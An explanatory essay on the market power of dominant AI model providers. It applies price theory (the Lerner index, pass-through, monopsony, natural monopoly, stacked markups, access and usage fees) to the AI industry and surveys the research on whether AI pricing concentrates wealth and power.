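# The pricing power of dominant AI providers, and whether competition remedies aimed at prices can check it

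## What prices do, and what market power does to them

Market power is the ability to profitably keep a price away from its competitive level. A seller with market power charges more than it could if it had close rivals, and a buyer with market power pays less. Economists and regulators have argued about market power for more than a century, chiefly over railways, electricity, gas and telephones. They now argue about it in artificial intelligence too, because a small number of companies supply the most capable AI models, the computing power that runs them and the chips that do the computing.

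The AI industry has four layers, each buying from the one below. From the bottom up, they are chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes chip production as highly concentrated, and names Nvidia, which designs the processors, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud layer, where companies rent out computing from their data centres, and changing provider can be hard and expensive. Models are the trained systems, which developers usually pay for by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) identifies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders. Many makers of applications, such as coding assistants or tools for reading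 contracts, pay for access to another company's model.

Today's AI companies own and invest in one another's layers (Ramzanali, 2026). Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. A start-up may well buy its model from a company that sells a competing product. During the dot-com boom, by contrast, young internet firms and the telecommunications companies that built networks for them were in separate businesses.

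People who worry about the AI industry disagree about how much prices matter. Some argue that overcharging builds fortunes and leverage that will be hard to undo later, so governments should act early. Others reply that rivals already keep prices down. A third group thinks providers' power comes mainly from being able to refuse supply, whatever the price. Judging between these views requires some price theory.

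### Hayek on prices and knowledge

The usual starting point is Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argues that central planners had mistaken the problem. No single mind knows every resource, every technique and everybody's wants. If one did, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic. People know local, short-lived facts, such as that a machine is standing idle, a colleague has an unused skill, or a ship is sailing half empty. Statistics cannot convey these facts to a central planner, because compiling statistics means lumping unlike things together.

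So the person on the spot has to decide, but that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy. Hayek argued that prices supply this information. In his example, someone finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, and the price of tin rises. Manufacturers who have never heard of the new use or the mine start to use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and suppliers look for more of everything affected. Tens of thousands of people adjust in the right direction, though only a handful know why. They do not need to know which of the two events happened, since either way tin has become scarcer and they should use less.

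A price signal is the information about cost and scarcity that a price gives to buyers, sellers and investors. Hayek wrote that these signals work less well as prices grow more rigid, although the other terms of a contract can then take over some of the adjustment. For example, a supplier whose list price never changes may still make customers wait longer or limit how much each can buy. He wrote almost nothing about monopoly in the same essay, beyond calling it a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, which many people talk about and few like when they see it. The comparison has some basis, since a monopolist does plan for a whole industry, but it gives no way to tell how far a monopoly price misleads the people who act on it.

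### Marginal cost and the markup

That requires knowing the marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a company that sells access to a model, the unit might be another million tokens, and the marginal cost is mostly electricity and time on the chips. Marginal cost excludes the cost of training the model, because the company has spent that money whether or not it sells the extra million tokens.

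If a customer values a unit at 50 and it costs 20 to supply, a sale makes the buyer and seller 30 better off in total, however they split the gain. At a price of 60, the customer doesn't buy and that gain is lost. Economists call this deadweight loss. A price below marginal cost is also wasteful. At a price of 15, someone who values the unit at 17 will buy it, even though supplying it uses 20 worth of resources. People buy all the units worth more than their cost, and none worth less, only when price equals marginal cost. This outcome is called allocative efficiency, and the gap between price and marginal cost is called the markup.

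This reasoning is so familiar now that it is easy to forget somebody had to work it out. The economist was Abba Lerner, who published it in 1934 as a graduate student. Elzinga and Mills, in *The Lerner Index of Monopoly Power*, quote Paul Samuelson's recollection that nobody at Chicago or Harvard could tell him in 1935 exactly why price should equal marginal cost. Before Lerner, economists had mostly looked for monopoly in the gap between price and average cost, which is to say in profit. Lerner moved attention to the gap between price and marginal cost, where the waste is. His measure, the Lerner index, is

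(P − MC) / P

where P is price and MC is marginal cost. It is zero when the two are equal, and 0.5 when the price is double the marginal cost. Lerner, oddly enough, was looking for a blueprint for a planned economy.

For a firm that sets its price to earn the most profit, the index equals one divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage of its sales that the firm loses when it raises its price by one percent. A firm that would lose five percent of its sales has an index of 0.2. What counts is the elasticity that the firm itself faces, including customers who would leave for a competitor, and so rivals matter a good deal. William Landes and Richard Posner made this explicit in 1981 with a formula for a dominant firm surrounded by small competitors, which Elzinga and Mills reproduce:

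Lerner index = s / (e + r(1 − s))

Here s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the elasticity of demand in the whole market, and r is the percentage by which the small rivals expand output when the price rises by one percent. Suppose the share is 60 percent and e is 1. If the rivals expand only a little, with r equal to 1, the index is about 0.43. If they expand a lot, with r equal to 5, it falls to 0.2, so the markup as a fraction of the price is less than half as large at the same market share. The formula assumes identical products and rivals who accept the going price, so it fits a commodity better than it fits AI models that differ in what they do well.

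### A monopoly worked through

An example with invented numbers shows where the money goes. Demand is P = 100 − Q, so the keenest buyer would pay just under 100 and each further sale needs a price lower by one. Marginal cost is 20 at every level of output, and the example excludes training costs for now.

Under competition, sellers undercut each other until the price reaches 20. At that price, they sell 80 units. Many buyers would have paid more, and the difference adds up to 3,200 (half of 80 times 80). Sellers just cover their costs, and there is no deadweight loss.

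If the market has only one seller, that seller must lower the price for everybody to sell another unit. At 40 units and a price of 60, its revenue is 2,400. Selling a forty-first unit would lower the price to 59 and raise revenue to 2,419. The extra 19 is less than the unit's cost of 20, so the seller stops at 40. (In general, the revenue from one more unit is 100 − 2Q, and setting this equal to 20 gives Q = 40.) The seller earns 40 above cost on each unit, for a profit of 1,600. The Lerner index is 40/60, or two thirds.

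Buyers keep 800 of their original surplus of 3,200, and 1,600 passes to the seller. The remaining 800 is deadweight loss, which nobody receives. It comes from the 40 units that people valued at between 20 and 60 and no longer buy. Anyone who uses the price to make business decisions will act as though each unit used up 60 worth of resources. They will hire staff, write worse software or go without, even though the cheaper tool could have done the job at a true cost to society of 20.

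The transfer of 1,600 is not itself counted as a loss, because the total is the same whoever holds the money, but some of it may become one. Joskow (2005), in *Regulation of Natural Monopolies*, points out that a monopolist has reason to spend resources on keeping its position, through lobbying or through spare capacity built to deter entrants, and that in principle such spending could consume the entire profit. A firm without rivals may also let its costs rise, so the figure of 800 is better read as a minimum.

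### How costs reach buyers

Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that shows up in the price. If the marginal cost in the example rises from 20 to 30, competitive sellers would also raise their price from 20 to 30. For the monopolist, selling 35 units at 65 is now most profitable, so it raises its price by 5, half the increase in its cost.

That holds for falling costs too. With this demand the monopoly price is (100 + cost)/2, so if engineers cut the marginal cost to zero, the price would still be 50. Buyers might reasonably take the lower price as a sign of healthy competition, even though they would be getting only half the saving.

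A pass-through rate of one half is specific to straight-line demand. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) explains that the rate depends on the curvature of demand, meaning whether buyers become more or less sensitive to further increases as the price rises. If the buyers who remain hardly care about price, the seller can pass on a great deal. The standard example is demand with constant elasticity, where a one percent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales. *Cost pass-through* (RBB Economics, 2014), a study for the British competition authority of the time, works through an example with an elasticity of 2, where the monopolist charges double its marginal cost. When the cost rises from 3 to 4, the price rises from 6 to 8, so pass-through is 200 percent.

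So a monopoly price carries information about cost, but an outsider needs to know the shape of demand to interpret it. Suppose a price rises by 5. If the sellers are competitive and have constant marginal cost, cost has risen by 5. If the seller is a monopolist, cost has risen by 10 with straight-line demand, but by only 2.5 with a constant demand elasticity of 2. RBB Economics found little research that had measured the shape of demand for real products. As a rough guide, Weyl and Fabinger suggest that pass-through, the change in price per unit change in cost, should be high for niche products that some people value enormously and others barely at all, and low for a tool that saves everybody about the same amount of money. AI models plausibly fit both descriptions, depending on the customer.

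The price could also rise to 65 without any change in cost. If demand in the example grows, so that the keenest buyer would now pay 110 instead of 100, and the cost stays at 20, the monopolist again charges 65. Competitive sellers would have kept charging 20 and sold more. Users in Hayek's tin market came to no harm by not knowing whether demand had grown or a mine had closed, because either one made tin scarce. Here the rise in demand has made nothing scarce, since the seller can supply any quantity at 20 apiece, yet the higher price still gives buyers a reason to economise. The monopoly price depends both on what the service costs and on what the seller believes its customers will put up with.

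Competitive sellers also pass on less than the whole of a cost increase when their marginal costs rise with output, and when only one of many competitors becomes less efficient, it cannot pass on any of the increase. Partial pass-through therefore can't serve as a test for monopoly. Most markets lie between monopoly and perfect competition. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the others' output as given. With straight-line demand, n firms pass on n/(n + 1) of a cost change that affects all of them. Three firms in the example would settle at a price of 40 and sell 60 units between them. They would pass on three quarters of a shared cost increase, and the deadweight loss would be 200, a quarter of what a monopolist causes. If just one of the three cut its own cost by 10, the price would fall by 2.5.

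Someone who could observe pass-through, or how prices respond to costs, could also work out how a market's benefits are divided. Weyl and Fabinger show that, for a monopolist with constant marginal cost, a suitable average of the pass-through rate equals the ratio of buyers' gains to the seller's profit, and a second average equals the ratio of deadweight loss to profit. Both ratios are one half in the example, where buyers keep 800, the deadweight loss is 800 and the profit is 1,600.

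### A single buyer

As Lerner acknowledged, his index leaves out monopsony, which is market power on the buying side. The logic is the same with the signs reversed.

Suppose a company is the only buyer of specialist contractors' work, and each contractor is worth 70 to it. Supply is w = 10 + L, where w is the pay per contractor and L is the number hired, so each additional contractor asks for one more than the last. If many companies competed for these contractors, pay would rise to 70 and all 60 contractors willing to work at that rate would be hired. The single buyer hires fewer. It can hire 30 contractors at 40 each, for a total of 1,200. A thirty-first would ask for 41, and if everyone receives the same rate, the total rises to 1,271. That contractor would add 71 to the company's costs but only 70 in value, so the company stops at 30 and pays 40.

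The contractors' gain over the least they would have accepted falls from 1,800 to 450. Of the 1,350 they lose, 900 goes to the company and 450 is deadweight loss, because 30 people go unhired whose work was worth more to the company than they were asking for it. Pay is also a misleading signal for a student deciding whether to learn this trade, who sees 40 when the work is worth 70.

Boal and Ransom, in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, give the counterpart of Lerner's rule. The gap between what work is worth and what it earns, as a fraction of pay, equals one divided by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage of staff an employer loses by cutting pay one percent. In the example the gap is 30/40, or 75 percent. They also explain why a legal minimum can help. If the law required 55, the company could no longer hold pay down by hiring less, and it would take all 45 people willing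 to work at that rate. Pay and employment would both go up. At a minimum of 80 it would hire nobody. (A cap on a monopolist's price works on the same principle, with the same danger of setting it wrongly.)

Employers' power to hold down pay seems to have depended less on the number of employers in town than on whether workers could leave. Boal and Ransom report that in Appalachian mining towns with one employer, the textbook case of monopsony, coal companies probably held pay only about 5 percent below the value of the work, because miners moved away so readily. The large effects they found were in professional baseball. Until 1976 a clause in players' contracts tied each of them to one team, and players earned less than half of what they brought in, possibly as little as a seventh. After experienced players became free to negotiate with other teams, the gap shrank, and by 1989 it had almost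 closed. Workers may also take time to leave. By one estimate for American hospitals, a one percent pay cut drove away 1.3 percent of nurses at once but 4 percent within three years.

*Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025), a review of the theory, explains why paying workers less than the value of their work is not necessarily inefficient. In the example, the entire loss of 450 came from people who were not hired. If the same 60 people would have worked at any wage, a lower wage would have moved money from them to the company without reducing the total value.

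### Why a firm with a training bill cannot charge marginal cost

The examples so far have ignored the most obvious fact about AI models, which is that they are very expensive to make. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, compare them with nineteenth-century railways: an enormous outlay first, and then a low cost for each prompt. Joskow writes the cost of such a firm as

C = F + cq

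where F is the fixed cost, c the marginal cost and q the quantity. The average cost of a unit is F/q + c, which falls as output grows but always stays above c. A firm that charges c gets back its running costs and nothing towards F.

If the earlier seller with a marginal cost of 20 must also pay 1,200 for training, it loses 1,200 at the efficient price of 20 and closes, or never opens. The lowest single price at which it breaks even is 40, where it sells 60 units and earns 20 on each. That price still causes a deadweight loss of 200, but the loss can't be reduced while covering the seller's costs without a subsidy or a device such as a fixed access fee combined with a low usage charge. A subsidy also has costs, since governments must fund it through taxes that distort other prices.

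This is the most important objection to reading the Lerner index as a measure of harm. At a price of 40, the index is 0.5, yet the firm makes no profit. Elzinga and Mills say marginal cost pricing is "neither feasible nor desirable" in industries with such front-loaded costs, including software and pharmaceuticals. An American court took the same view in 1995. The Justice Department had argued that Kodak had market power in photographic film because its price was twice its short-run marginal cost, again an index of 0.5. The court was not persuaded, citing the enormous expenses of the film business that short-run marginal cost leaves out. Competitors operating at full capacity can also have markups that have nothing to do with monopoly.

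Still, the cost of training does not justify every markup. An unchecked monopolist would charge 60 in the example whether training had cost 1,200 or nothing, because the training bill is the same however many units it sells and so does not affect which price earns the most. It sells 40 units at that price, so with a bill of 1,200, 30 of its markup of 40 covers training and the other 10 is profit. A markup of 20 would have covered the same bill, spread over 60 units. A real company's markup is hard to split this way because models date quickly and their makers must soon pay to train the next one. The split depends on how many months of sales are expected to cover each model's training bill.

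High fixed costs also limit how many firms a market can support. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Formally, the cost C(Q) of producing total output Q is less than C(q₁) + C(q₂) for every way of dividing Q into q₁ and q₂ between two firms. With a training cost of 1,200, one firm can produce 60 units for 2,400, while two firms need 3,600. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory big enough to make all the ping-pong balls in the world. If somebody builds a second one, the two owners compete the price down to marginal cost and neither recovers the cost of the building. Even under the gentler competition of Cournot's model, two firms in the training example would each earn only about 711 before paying the 1,200 for training, so one would have to leave the market.

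The definition of a natural monopoly concerns cost and does not settle what policy should follow. If training cost only 200, one firm would still be the cheapest way to supply the market, so it would still be a natural monopoly by the formula. But three competitors could each earn 400 and cover their own training costs. Compared with a monopoly, society would spend 400 more on duplicate training but lose 600 less to high prices. Joskow argues more generally that many industries with economies of scale give up little by having several firms, and warns against treating the technical label as a verdict on whether to regulate. Whether the label fits AI is also disputed. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib reply that a model nearly as good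 as the best costs far less to train if one is willing to wait six months.

### Markups on top of markups

AI is supplied in layers, so the final buyer may pay several markups at once. Suppose the original monopoly is split into two firms, each a monopolist in its own layer. The first supplies computing at a marginal cost of 20 and charges the second 60. The second turns the computing into a finished service at no further cost. It treats 60 as its own cost and charges the public 80. The public buys only 20 units, and the deadweight loss is 1,800, more than twice the loss from a single monopolist. The two firms together earn 1,200, less than the 1,600 that one company owning both layers would earn. A merger would benefit both the firms and their customers.

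A change in cost can also shrink as it passes along the chain to the public. RBB Economics notes that the pass-through rate along a chain is the product of the rates at each step. Here each step passes on half, so a rise of 10 in the cost of computing adds 5 to the price one firm charges the other and 2.5 to the price the public pays. With a third such step, the public's price would rise by 1.25. If demand is steeply curved, each step could instead magnify the change.

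Contracts can remove the extra markup. Common ownership can too, which is one legitimate reason for a company to own several layers. The drawback is that a company that owns the layer below its competitors sells them something they need and sets the terms.

### Wealth and power

Narechania and Sitaraman list several harms from monopoly in AI, including distorted markets and weaker innovation, and add that it can help concentrate private power. Concentration of power here means that a few actors can make others comply, or can escape the control that others would otherwise have over them. For example, a supplier has this power over a customer who must accept new conditions or shut down, and a company has it over a government that wants to enforce a law against the company but cannot.

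Wealth is different from power, although the two often occur together. The monopolist in the example collects 1,600. If its customers could manage without it and the courts can bind it, it is rich but not especially powerful. A supplier that charges 20 makes no profit, but it could still dictate to businesses that have no other supplier. Goldstein and Salib describe a future roughly like this second case, in which AI companies have no monopoly power and earn very thin margins "and nonetheless are immensely powerful".

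## The case that AI pricing power concentrates wealth and power

People who want governments to act early on AI prices expect wealth and power to reinforce each other. They argue that high training costs will leave room for only a few providers. Those providers would then extend their position into cloud computing and applications, charge well above cost, and use the money to gain influence over governments and dependent businesses. The evidence is fairly good for the early steps and weaker for the later ones.

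### Why only a few providers may survive

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why AI providers benefit from scale. Training the base model is the largest fixed cost. For Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, the computing alone cost an estimated $130 million. Adapting a model to a particular use costs much less, and answering one more request costs less still. Because the same model can correct a program or plan a holiday, a provider can spread the cost of training it over many industries.

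Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing to train the largest models roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. In the earlier example, with demand of P = 100 − Q and a marginal cost of 20, five firms under Cournot competition would each earn about 178 before paying for training, two would earn 711 each, and a monopolist would earn 1,600. Five firms could therefore each cover a training bill of 150. If the bill tripled to 450, only two could cover it, and if it tripled again, only one could. But if the number of customers also tripled each year, all five could stay. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether training bills or the market will grow faster.

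They also compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets began with one pioneer, then attracted many entrants who lost money for years in the hope of earning monopoly profits. Most eventually gave up, and the few survivors began to earn those profits. Some of the forces behind that history are present in AI too, such as economies of scale and users' reluctance to switch. Others are weaker, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins and user data is not the main source of better models.

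AI research has a feedback loop that the platforms lacked. A company with a better internal model can use it to build the next model faster and pull further ahead, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. When Korinek and Vipra were writing, Google had just announced that AI generated over a quarter of its new code. If every leading company speeds up equally, none of them gains a lead from the loop.

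The market that Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 does not fit this case well. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI as far ahead. Fourteen months later, 16 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra write that there would be little reason for concern if competition stayed this fierce.

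Supporters of early action can answer that platform markets also looked competitive while everyone was losing money. That is a fair point, but it makes their view hard to test, since both high and low prices would count as signs of a coming monopoly. A better test might be whether new companies replace those that drop out. xAI's entry suggests they can, at least if the founder is willing to spend enormous sums.

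### Extension into neighbouring layers

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, find concentration both within and across layers of the industry. In 2024, for example, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud provider, and was building competing models. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, quote the Microsoft chief executive's remark about OpenAI, "We are below them, above them, around them," as evidence that Microsoft had the upper hand. They also describe how some of the money a cloud company invests in a model developer returns to the cloud company when the developer rents its computers.

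For applications, Stucke and Ezrachi draw a parallel with Google's Android phone operating system. Google first attracted phone makers and app developers with open terms. It tightened those terms once Android ran on about three quarters of the world's mobile devices, according to the US government's case against the company. Phone makers who wanted Google's app store had to use its version of Android and feature its search engine, and Google charged developers 15 to 30 percent.

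Stucke and Ezrachi fear the same will happen to developers who build on another company's AI model. Their customers' requests flow to the provider, which can use them to improve the model. The model also adapts to each customer's habits and style, which makes leaving it more inconvenient. A provider could trap developers this way, but the parallel isn't evidence that any AI company has yet done so. Common technical standards, which Korinek and Vipra suggest, would make it easier to leave.

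### From profits to influence

The AI boom provides the best evidence that companies can use their profits to gain a strong position in new markets. Stucke and Ezrachi report that the five largest American technology companies spent over $100 billion on capital improvements in the first half of 2024, mainly for AI. Microsoft had reportedly put more than $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023, and Google and Amazon had together put more than $6 billion into Anthropic. Companies that already dominated search, shopping or office software could therefore buy a position in AI. But their investments also created competition, because Anthropic would have found it much harder to challenge OpenAI without Google's and Amazon's money.

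Governments may depend on a provider as much as businesses do. The European Union can set its own rules, but it has no leading AI company, and Korinek and Vipra warn that burdensome rules could drive foreign providers away. Google and Anthropic released early models later in Europe than elsewhere. Sitaraman and Narechania (2023), in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, count threats to national security and resilience among the harms of monopoly. Losing domestic firms that are costly to rebuild would further weaken a country's bargaining position, because it would have fewer alternatives in a dispute with its supplier.

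Wealth can also weaken the law at home. Stucke and Ezrachi describe a hearing in early 2024 at which US senators berated Meta's chief executive and promised new regulation. The next day, Meta's shares rose by over 20 percent. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that investors saw no threat to the company's dominance. However, a one-day rise in share price is weak evidence because it has many possible causes.

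The largest claims concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Korinek and Vipra argue that the market for models would then be the whole economy, and that whoever controlled such systems would probably accumulate unprecedented power, well beyond economic matters. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, and describes it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. Korinek and Vipra give the subject only two paragraphs and do not explain how market share would become political control. The argument depends mostly on this step, which is also its least developed part. Possible routes include lobbying, or a state becoming unable to run its own offices without the provider.

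The case for acting early is that dominance is hard to undo. Competition officials told Stucke and Ezrachi that their agencies had missed or underrated the forces that produced today's technology giants. Remedies came late and were often only fines, and the companies kept their positions. Korinek and Vipra agree that preventing concentration could check power as well as keep markets competitive, though they warn regulators against focusing on the problems of earlier technologies. They also see a risk that the older platforms did not pose, which is that companies racing to stay ahead may cut corners on safety. Protecting safety might then require limiting competition.

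### Usage fees and access fees

How much a dominant provider can take from its customers depends on which charges it can set. A usage fee is a charge per unit, such as the price of a million tokens. An access fee is a fixed charge for the right to buy at all, such as a monthly subscription. Korinek and Vipra note that subscriptions also discourage people from signing up with several providers.

If all the demand in the linear example came from one business and the seller could charge only a usage fee, the price would still be 60, and the surplus would still be 800 for the buyer and 1,600 for the seller.

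A regulator now caps the usage fee at the marginal cost of 20 but leaves the access fee alone. At that price, the buyer would buy 80 units and gain 3,200 from them before paying the access fee. A seller that knows this can charge an access fee of up to 3,200.

| Fees | Units bought | Buyer keeps | Seller earns above marginal cost | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee 60, no access fee | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |
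| Usage fee 60, access fee 800 | 40 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Usage fee 20, access fee 3,200 | 80 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Usage fee 20, access fee 1,200 | 80 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

By the usual economic standard, the cap is a complete success, because the Lerner index falls from two thirds to zero and the deadweight loss disappears. But the seller's income doubles, the rent reaches its maximum, and the buyer is worse off than under the monopoly price. Someone who cares about concentrated wealth should therefore not welcome this result, even though it eliminates waste.

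The seller would have chosen these fees without any regulator, because a lower usage fee makes the right to buy more valuable. A low price per token therefore doesn't prove that the rent is small. In the last row of the table, the regulator also caps the access fee at 1,200, the training bill in an earlier example, so the seller covers its costs and the buyer keeps the rest.

Even here, large rents don't necessarily give the seller leverage over a particular customer. A buyer who keeps none of the gains from the purchase loses nothing by walking away, so the seller has no further hold over it unless the buyer has already spent heavily on fitting its business around the seller's product. The seller gains power from the 3,200 mainly by using it to buy things such as competitors, computing capacity or political influence.

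It is also harder for the seller to capture all of its customers' gains when customers differ. Suppose a second, smaller buyer would buy 20 units at a price of 20 and gain 800 from them. If the seller must charge both buyers the same fees, it does best to keep the access fee at 3,200 and lose the smaller one. The harm from an access fee can therefore be easy to miss, because the firms it shuts out may never have opened.

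### A country that imports its AI

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study how both fees affect a whole economy. They model a country that buys its AI from a foreign monopolist and has two sectors, neither of which exports. The first sector, such as care work, employs skilled and unskilled people and does not use AI. In the second, many firms sell slightly different products, and new firms enter until they just break even. These firms can adopt AI, and those that do no longer need any unskilled workers. The displaced workers move to the first sector, where each additional worker adds less output than the one before, so their pay falls.

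Each firm in the AI-using sector pays a fixed licence fee, F, which goes back to the country's households. If it adopts AI, it also pays the monopolist a usage fee, u, on every unit it produces and an access fee, a. With free entry, the number of firms is

N = bY / (σ(F + a))

where Y is national income, b is the share of income that households spend on these firms' products, and σ measures how readily households swap one product for another. At a given income, an access fee equal to the licence fee halves the number of firms. Households then have less variety to choose from, and Athey and Scott Morton count that as a rise in the cost of living. The usage fee raises the cost of living more directly. Firms set their prices at a fixed multiple of their unit cost, so they pass the fee on with a markup on top.

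The monopolist's fees have a ceiling, because a firm can go back to producing without AI. Athey and Scott Morton call this ceiling the adoption frontier:

u ≤ c × (F / (F + a))^(1/(σ − 1)) − h

Here c is the cost of producing a unit without AI, and h is the cost of the skilled labour a firm still needs with AI. The higher the access fee, the lower the usage fee firms will accept. In this economy, the monopolist's only competition is the old production method, which uses unskilled labour. That labour became cheaper when other firms adopted AI and displaced workers, so c has fallen too.

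An example with invented numbers shows how the two fees trade off. Suppose σ is 3, c is 100 and h is 20, with wages and national income held fixed. Without an access fee, the monopolist can charge a usage fee of up to 80, which takes 53 percent of what households spend on the sector's products. If it can charge both fees, its best choice is a usage fee of about 38 and an access fee nearly twice the licence fee, which together take 66 percent of that spending.

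Now suppose a regulator caps the usage fee at 30. The monopolist responds by raising the access fee to three times the licence fee. Its income from usage fees falls from 44 to 40 percent of household spending on these products, but its income from access fees rises from 22 to 25 percent, so its combined income from the two fees falls by about one percentage point.

Households gain nothing from the cap in this example. Athey and Scott Morton compare their real income with AI and without it by multiplying three terms:

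(c₀ / c₁)^b × (F / (F + a))^(b/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁ / Y₀)^(1 + b/(σ − 1))

The first term compares unit costs before and after AI, the second reflects the loss of variety, and the third compares national incomes. Suppose households spend half their income on these products, so that b is 0.5, and the unit cost was 100 before AI. Under the cap, AI lowers the unit cost to 50, which multiplies real income by 1.41. But only a quarter of the firms remain, which multiplies real income by 0.71 and exactly cancels the gain. Substituting the frontier formula into the first two terms shows that they cancel for any pair of fees on the frontier, so the monopolist takes the whole cost saving whichever of these pairs it charges.

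That is why Athey and Scott Morton advise regulating both fees. They prove that a monopolist will charge as much as the frontier allows if skilled and unskilled workers can easily substitute for each other in the sector without AI. If the workers can't, high fees may shrink the country's income so much that the monopolist prefers to charge less.

### When displaced workers lose twice

Economists usually expect workers who lose out to a cheap import to gain when its price rises, because businesses start hiring them again. Athey and Scott Morton look for cases where this doesn't happen. In what they call "double harm," displaced workers lose when AI arrives at a low price and again when the provider raises it.

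It can happen in their economy because a firm either adopts AI completely or not at all. A slightly higher usage fee doesn't bring back a single unskilled job, but it does make the products dearer and reduces the number of firms. Some skilled workers move into care work as the AI-using sector shrinks, and this raises unskilled pay a little, since the two groups work together. Displaced workers are worse off if

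b × (rise in unit cost + fall in national income / (σ − 1)) > rise in unskilled pay

with all the changes in percent. Suppose that b is 0.5 and σ is 3, and that a higher usage fee raises unit costs by 4 percent and lowers national income by 1 percent. The cost of living then rises by 2.25 percent. If unskilled pay rises by only 1 percent, displaced workers have lost for a second time.

How much unskilled pay rises depends on the work outside the AI-using sector. If skilled and unskilled workers are close substitutes there, unskilled pay hardly rises and both groups lose. If the work needs them in fixed proportions, unskilled workers may even gain. The first harm is not certain either, though Athey and Scott Morton think it typical. In a simpler version of the model, where the country trades both goods at world prices, double harm requires an unusual pattern in which cheaper AI first shifts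 the industry that uses it towards skilled workers and then, when AI is very cheap, back towards unskilled ones.

The most important assumption is that the monopolist's profits leave the country. National income in the model therefore includes wages and licence fees but none of the money paid for AI. If the monopolist's owners lived in the country, payments for AI would be a transfer between residents that the government could tax, and the country would be much less likely to lose from AI. High prices and missing firms would still do damage. The assumption fits most countries, because they buy their AI from abroad. It fits the United States less well, although Athey and Scott Morton argue that it is a useful approximation wherever profits do not circulate widely. They add that concentrated ownership may give domestic owners the political power to resist taxes.

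Other assumptions push in the same direction. The models have only one provider, with no rivals or open-weight models to limit its prices, and it pays nothing to train or run its AI. Every dollar it collects is therefore rent, and capping its fees can't discourage it from building the next model. Athey and Scott Morton acknowledge that real caps might do so. They call their models deliberately stylised and have not estimated them for any actual country. The models show that pricing power could turn a useful technology into a national loss, but whether it does depends on how much providers can actually charge.

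### Whether expensive AI protects workers

Some people would welcome high AI prices because they slow the replacement of workers. Economists have proposed taxing automation for much the same reason. If this reasoning is right, a monopolist's markup does some good, and forcing prices down could hurt the workers whom critics of monopoly want to help.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *The Price of Intelligence*, take this objection seriously. They ask what a monopolist should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. (Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Their answer is a modified version of Lerner's rule:

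(P − MC) / P = M / ε

Here ε is the elasticity of demand that the firm faces, and M sums up its motives. For a firm that wants only profit, M is 1. Concern for efficiency lowers M towards zero, the point at which the firm charges marginal cost. Concern for poorer workers can raise or lower M, depending on whose jobs the AI does. A wish to avoid disrupting the labour market always raises it, possibly above 1.

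Lehr and Restrepo then apply their model to American data for 525 occupations. They assume that in each one an AI can do the same work at half the cost of a person, and that 4 percent of the affected workers move to other work each year. They express markups as a percentage of cost, whereas the Lerner index uses the price. A firm that seeks only profit starts with a markup of about 32 percent, which rises to 50 percent as competing workers leave the occupation. A firm that gives up a dollar of profit whenever society gains at least two starts at about 15 percent and ends at 20. If that firm also cares about inequality, its markup changes by at most one percentage point.

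High AI prices do protect workers' pay in these calculations, because the AI's work is indistinguishable from a person's and both earn the same rate. If the AI does the work at half the old cost, a 32 percent markup leaves workers with about 66 percent of their former pay, while a 15 percent markup leaves them with less than 58 percent.

But raising the price of AI is a very expensive way to help these workers. At the lower price, the AI does about four times as much work as people in the occupation did before. When the price rises, buyers pay more for all of that work, and roughly 80 cents of each extra dollar goes to the AI company and 20 cents to workers. The workers also aren't especially poor. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid people in the United States, but on average they live in households at the 42nd percentile of income, and many of the poorest households have no earnings to protect.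 Lehr and Restrepo find that a government that cared equally about welfare and stable jobs, and whose only tool was the price of AI, would choose an initial markup of about 7 percent for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1 percent for AI that replaces the highest-paid. In the long run, it would choose no markup.

These figures depend on the assumption that the AI company's profits have some value to society, but they exclude any political danger from concentrating those profits. Including that danger would strengthen the case against high markups. Lehr and Restrepo also set aside catastrophic risks from AI, which might justify slowing its spread.

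They allow two exceptions. A firm that cares about stable jobs as much as welfare should charge close to the monopoly price at first, particularly for AI that replaces low-paid workers, then lower its price as displaced workers find other work. The objection is also stronger where AI companies compete. If the price is already close to marginal cost, raising it slightly loses few worthwhile sales, and the benefit to workers can outweigh that loss. So the case for forcing AI prices down is strongest against a monopolist, and weaker the more competition there already is.

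## The case that competition already restrains AI prices

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, wrote their essay in reply to Narechania and Sitaraman's case for early regulation. They argue that competitors can cheaply reproduce the previous best model, that having the most users no longer gives a company a decisive advantage, and that products differ enough for several sellers to survive. They add that if a few companies did gain some market power, the profits might pay for better models. They advise governments to do nothing about market power for now.

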